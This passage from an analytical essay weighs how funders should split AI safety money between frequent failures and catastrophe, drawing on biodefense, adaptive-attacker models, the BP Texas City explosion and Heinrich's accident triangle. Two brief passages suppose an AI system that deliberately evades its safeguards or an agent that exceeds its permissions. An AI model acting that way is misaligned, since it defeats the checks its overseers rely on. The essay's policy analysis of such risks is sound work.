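With logarithmic returns, the calculation takes the ratio of each threat's actual share to its correct share, raises it to the power of the correct share, and multiplies the results. Here that is 2.5^(1/3) × 0.25^(2/3), or about 0.54. The misdirected budget does only as much good as a well-divided one 54% of its size. Other mistakes have different prices:

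| True yearly chance | Chance funders act on | Share to catastrophe | Size of an equally good, well-divided budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 83% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 33% | 59% |

A twofold error wastes only 6% of the budget, so funders needn't spend long arguing about one, but a tenfold error wastes almost half. Underestimating a threat wastes nearly as much as overestimating it, which matters because a long quiet period can make a catastrophe seem less likely than it is.

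The loss from misjudging the chance of a threat also depends on how returns change with spending. If returns grow with the square root of spending, overestimating that chance tenfold means the budget does only as much good as a correctly divided budget 38% of its size.

### When other donors have already chosen

The best grant also depends on what others give. Suppose other donors spend $70 million on preventing the catastrophe and $30 million on preventing frequent failures, and a new funder adds $20 million, for a total of $120 million. If a third of the total should go toward the catastrophe, the target is $40 million. Other donors already exceed that, so the new funder should put all $20 million toward frequent failures. If 72% should go toward the catastrophe, the target is about $86 million, so the new funder should put about $16 million toward the catastrophe and about $4 million toward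 frequent failures.

The new funder's choice depends much more on the probability of catastrophe than the ideal division of the whole field does. In this example, the funder should give everything to frequent failures if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 0.028%, and everything to the catastrophe if it is above 0.06%. Those thresholds differ by a factor of about two, and forecasters disagree by far more than that, so two careful funders could easily make opposite grants without either making an obvious mistake.

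### When a dual-purpose programme is worth the money

Dual-purpose programmes can reduce the need to choose between threats, but only some are worth funding. Suppose the funder has already found the best split between dedicated programmes, so the next dollar does the same amount of good, *m*, against either threat. Say a dollar spent on a dual-purpose programme is a fraction *a* as effective against the catastrophe as a dedicated dollar, and a fraction *b* as effective against frequent failures. Moving a dollar to that programme loses *m* and gains *am* + *bm*, so the move does more good overall if *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

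A programme therefore passes if it is more than half as effective against each threat as a programme dedicated to that threat. One that is 80% as effective against the catastrophe but only 10% as effective against frequent failures does not pass, even though it works against both. Sell and Watson's label for biodefense programmes would apply equally to either programme.

The threshold is lower when the funder has the probabilities wrong. In the salience example, with 83% of the money on the catastrophe and a true chance of 0.01%, the next dollar does ten times as much good against frequent failures. Moving a dollar from the catastrophe programme to a dual-purpose one then does more good if *a* + 10*b* is greater than 1. A programme only a tenth as effective as dedicated work on frequent failures breaks even on that benefit alone. Moving the dollar straight to frequent failures would be better,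 but the funder doesn't know that, and a dual-purpose programme partly insures against mistakes in the estimate.

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) models a similar choice among protecting against terrorism, natural disasters or both. In the model, a terrorist decides how hard to attack, so a defence's effectiveness isn't fixed in advance as it is in the simple threshold.

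### Where AI differs from biodefense

Companies already have a commercial reason to fix many frequent failures, whereas nobody had one to make anthrax vaccine for civilians. This can reverse the advice to the funder with $20 million. If companies spend another $150 million on the same frequent failures, and that money is as useful as the other donors' money, the funder should spend everything on preventing the catastrophe, even if the target share for that work is only a third.

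That reasoning applies only to failures that hurt paying customers. A deepfake victim is usually not a customer of the company whose model made the deepfake, and a rejected job applicant doesn't choose the hiring software. Funders interested in everyday harm should look first at harms to people who aren't customers, where commercial spending is likely to be lowest.

AI threats also change much faster than germs. Anthrax stayed the same bacterium throughout the years the government stockpiled vaccine against it. Economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a scenario in which an AI company needs only 18 months to get from a system that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. If the yearly chance of the invented catastrophe doubled three times, from 0.01% to 0.08%, its proper share of the budget would rise from 33% to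 80%. A funder who kept the original split would then get only as much value as from a properly split budget 63% of the size.

Fast change is a reason to review budgets often, but not to delay spending until the danger is clearer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so a company should do more of its safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. This holds only if the knowledge stays useful as the systems change. A method that works only on this year's models soon loses its value, as a vaccine with a short shelf life does.

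### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a natural disaster, an attacker may study the defences and change plans. Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, engineers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built this difference into a model of government spending in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007). In the model, a defender divides money between the two threats, and an attacker decides how much effort to put into attacking. The chance of damage rises with the attacker's effort and falls with spending on defence.

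More defence can make the attacker try harder or give up. In one case they examine, the attacker values the target highly, and the chance that an attack does damage is *a*/[10(*a* + *d* + 1)], where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is spending on defence. With no defence, the attacker does best with about 6 units of effort, and the chance of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5 units, the attacker roughly doubles the effort to 12.5, and the chance falls to 5%. A defender who expected the attacker's effort to stay the same would predict 3.3%, so the defence achieves only about two-thirds of the expected reduction. At 49 units of defence, the attacker gives up.

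Defence is harder when there are many targets, because the attacker can switch to one with less protection. Protecting each target separately then becomes a worse investment, while protection against natural disasters keeps its value because storms don't shift toward less protected towns. Zhuang and Bier concluded that Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters "may have been misplaced", although the department had helped to fund their research. They made an exception for measures such as intelligence and border security, which protect many targets at once.

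The model was intended to give general insights rather than exact budgets, and it assumes that both sides know each other's goals and options. The point about many targets still applies well to fraud and cyberattacks. Protecting one hospital's computers may send an attacker to the next hospital, while fixing a flaw in software that all hospitals use protects them all. The point doesn't apply to an AI system that invents a citation by mistake. A system that deliberately evades its safeguards would be more like an attacker, so a safeguard that works in ordinary tests might be less effective against it.

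### Research that adds to the danger

Defensive research can also create risk, as critics of biodefense argued after the FBI traced the anthrax letters to an Army laboratory. The simplest way to account for this is to subtract the harm from the benefit. If a project's findings reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 5% but its methods help other people increase it by 2%, the project is worth 60% of what it seemed.

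The harm is usually much harder to estimate than the benefit. Clancy tried to estimate both for science as a whole, weighing gains in health and income against the chance that new knowledge helps someone build a pandemic virus. The gains outweigh the harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, far more than either group of forecasters expected. The result is less clear if those dangers could end civilization. In one version of the model, a person who accepts the experts' forecasts and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster.

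In AI, the same research often improves both safety and capability. For example, a better way to make a system follow instructions also makes the system more useful, and so more profitable to develop further. Funders can ask applicants who else would use the results and how. Some useful projects will still carry risk, and a small risk may be worth accepting.

### Whether fixing small failures prevents large ones

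A funder could avoid much of this problem if frequent failures and catastrophes had the same causes, because work on the small failures would then prevent the large ones too. Industrial safety specialists have tested this idea for decades, and an explosion at an oil refinery shows how it can mislead.

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an outdated venting system, shot out of a stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents.

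The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, and BP had treated this as a sign that it was safe. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, explained the mistake. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions through sound equipment, maintenance and alarms. BP had become much better at personal safety, and its falling injury rate created "a false sense of confidence" about process safety.

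The CSB found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, had also paid less attention to rare disasters because it concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. But the explosion had other causes too. BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in poor repair. We can't tell how much of the disaster a better measure of safety would have prevented.

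In earlier years, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the tower had held too much liquid during most restarts. These smaller failures were much better warnings than workers' falls because they involved the same equipment and the same mistake, but neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them.

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety specialist. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) points out that nobody can check Heinrich's data and that Heinrich changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions without explanation.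 He also counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so the top of his triangle was not limited to deaths.

Manuele's better evidence comes from American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims of every size he lists became less common, but those above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as those below $2,000. This is strong evidence against a fixed ratio, though work on small accidents may still have prevented some large ones. Marriott's *Triangular fallacy* goes further and argues that minor and major accidents have few or no causal links, so work on minor ones distracts from the serious danger.

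The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether incidents in one year predicted a death in the next. The table gives the change in the odds of a fatal year for each additional incident:

| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
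|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 times | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | No clear effect |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

Most of the apparent effect came from mine size, since mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. Some incidents still predicted deaths after adjustment for hours worked. The incidents without injury included fires, explosions and roof falls, which can easily kill, and this may be why they still predicted deaths when many actual injuries did not. But bad equipment could cause both the incidents and the deaths, in which case preventing the incidents would save lives only if that meant fixing the equipment.

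Work on small AI failures is more likely to help prevent a large one if both happen in the same way. Correcting false legal citations probably does little to prevent loss of control, but investigating why an agent exceeded its permissions might do a lot, even if the agent caused no damage. Funders could count such investigations as dual-purpose work, but they should estimate the benefits for small and large failures separately instead of assuming that progress on one brings progress on the other.

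### Safeguards against salience

Funders can adopt rules that limit how much a vivid event shifts their spending. Four plausible ones are spending floors, written triggers, delayed reviews and expiry dates. The arguments for these rules are stronger than the evidence, which comes mostly from models and from organizations that lacked such rules.

A spending floor reserves a minimum share for each threat. In the salience example, suppose a rule had reserved 30% for frequent failures. Funders who overestimated the catastrophe tenfold would have given it 70% instead of 83%, and their budget would have done as much good as one 75% of its size, rather than one 54% of its size. If the alarming estimate had been right, the floor would have reduced the budget's value by only about 5%, which seems a small loss for that protection.

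Most of the floors proposed for AI companies cover safety as a whole rather than each threat. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and a proposal by the AI Futures Project for minimum shares for safety research and for customers. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. But the model simulates only one company, and a real company could relabel ordinary research as safety work. Floors can also preserve an old mistake, as when BioShield's money stayed restricted to declared threats.

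A written trigger states in advance what evidence will change a funder's spending. A funder might promise to increase biosecurity spending if AI helps novices complete a particular laboratory task twice as often. This makes it harder to choose a standard after seeing a frightening story. But people can still ignore the evidence. BP already tracked some measures of process safety, but the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that the company apparently didn't understand or accept what they indicated. A trigger therefore needs a named person who must act on it, and preferably someone outside the organization who can see whether that person did.

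After an incident, a funder could pay for urgent repairs immediately but wait three months before reviewing the long-term split, to give people time to calm down and collect facts. Reviewers should then estimate how much more likely the incident was if the danger is high than if it is low. In the example with two equally likely estimates, an incident that was twice as likely under the higher one should raise the catastrophe's share from 72% to 77%. A much larger change would need stronger evidence. Studies of insurance and disaster relief show that alarm affects decisions, but they don't show that waiting improves them. Three months is also a long time when AI systems are changing quickly.

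There is a good case for giving programmes expiry dates, so that they end unless the funder decides to renew them. Biodefense spending stayed high for years without another attack, and the government came to rely on a stockpile supplier it could not easily drop. But expiry dates make more sense for purchases and narrow projects than for core staff, because a laboratory or health department can't quickly replace the people it loses. Core staff need longer commitments and early notice of any cut.

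A floor is probably the best of these to try first, because it is simple and does little harm if the alarm turns out to be justified. Funders could learn more by recording their intended split before an event, any changes they make afterwards, and whether they still agree with those changes a year later.

### How much to spend in total

A well-divided budget may still be too small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) addresses the question of size using the $10 million value that federal agencies usually place on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual national income per person.

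Jones, an economist at Stanford, then allows for the possibility that the money won't work very well. His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Even so, the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, without counting future generations. Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of cases and zero in 33%.

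The zeros occur when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. The forecasting tournament's two estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. If we spread each probability evenly over the decades and keep Jones's other assumptions, the lower estimate justifies spending nothing and the higher one justifies spending about 5% of national income. Disagreement about the probability therefore affects the total budget as much as it affects how it is divided.

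A result of zero from Jones is weak evidence against a small, promising project, because he doesn't assume that the first projects are unusually good. In his main case, spending 1% of American income (roughly $290 billion) every year for a decade removes only about 7% of the removable risk. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about $1 billion on AI safety this year. A funder of that size can still look for projects that do much better than Jones's average.

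The case for a much larger total is strong if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but it doesn't justify reaching that total in a year or two. The surge in American biodefense spending was far smaller, yet it drew scientists away from other diseases and led to the failed VaxGen contract.
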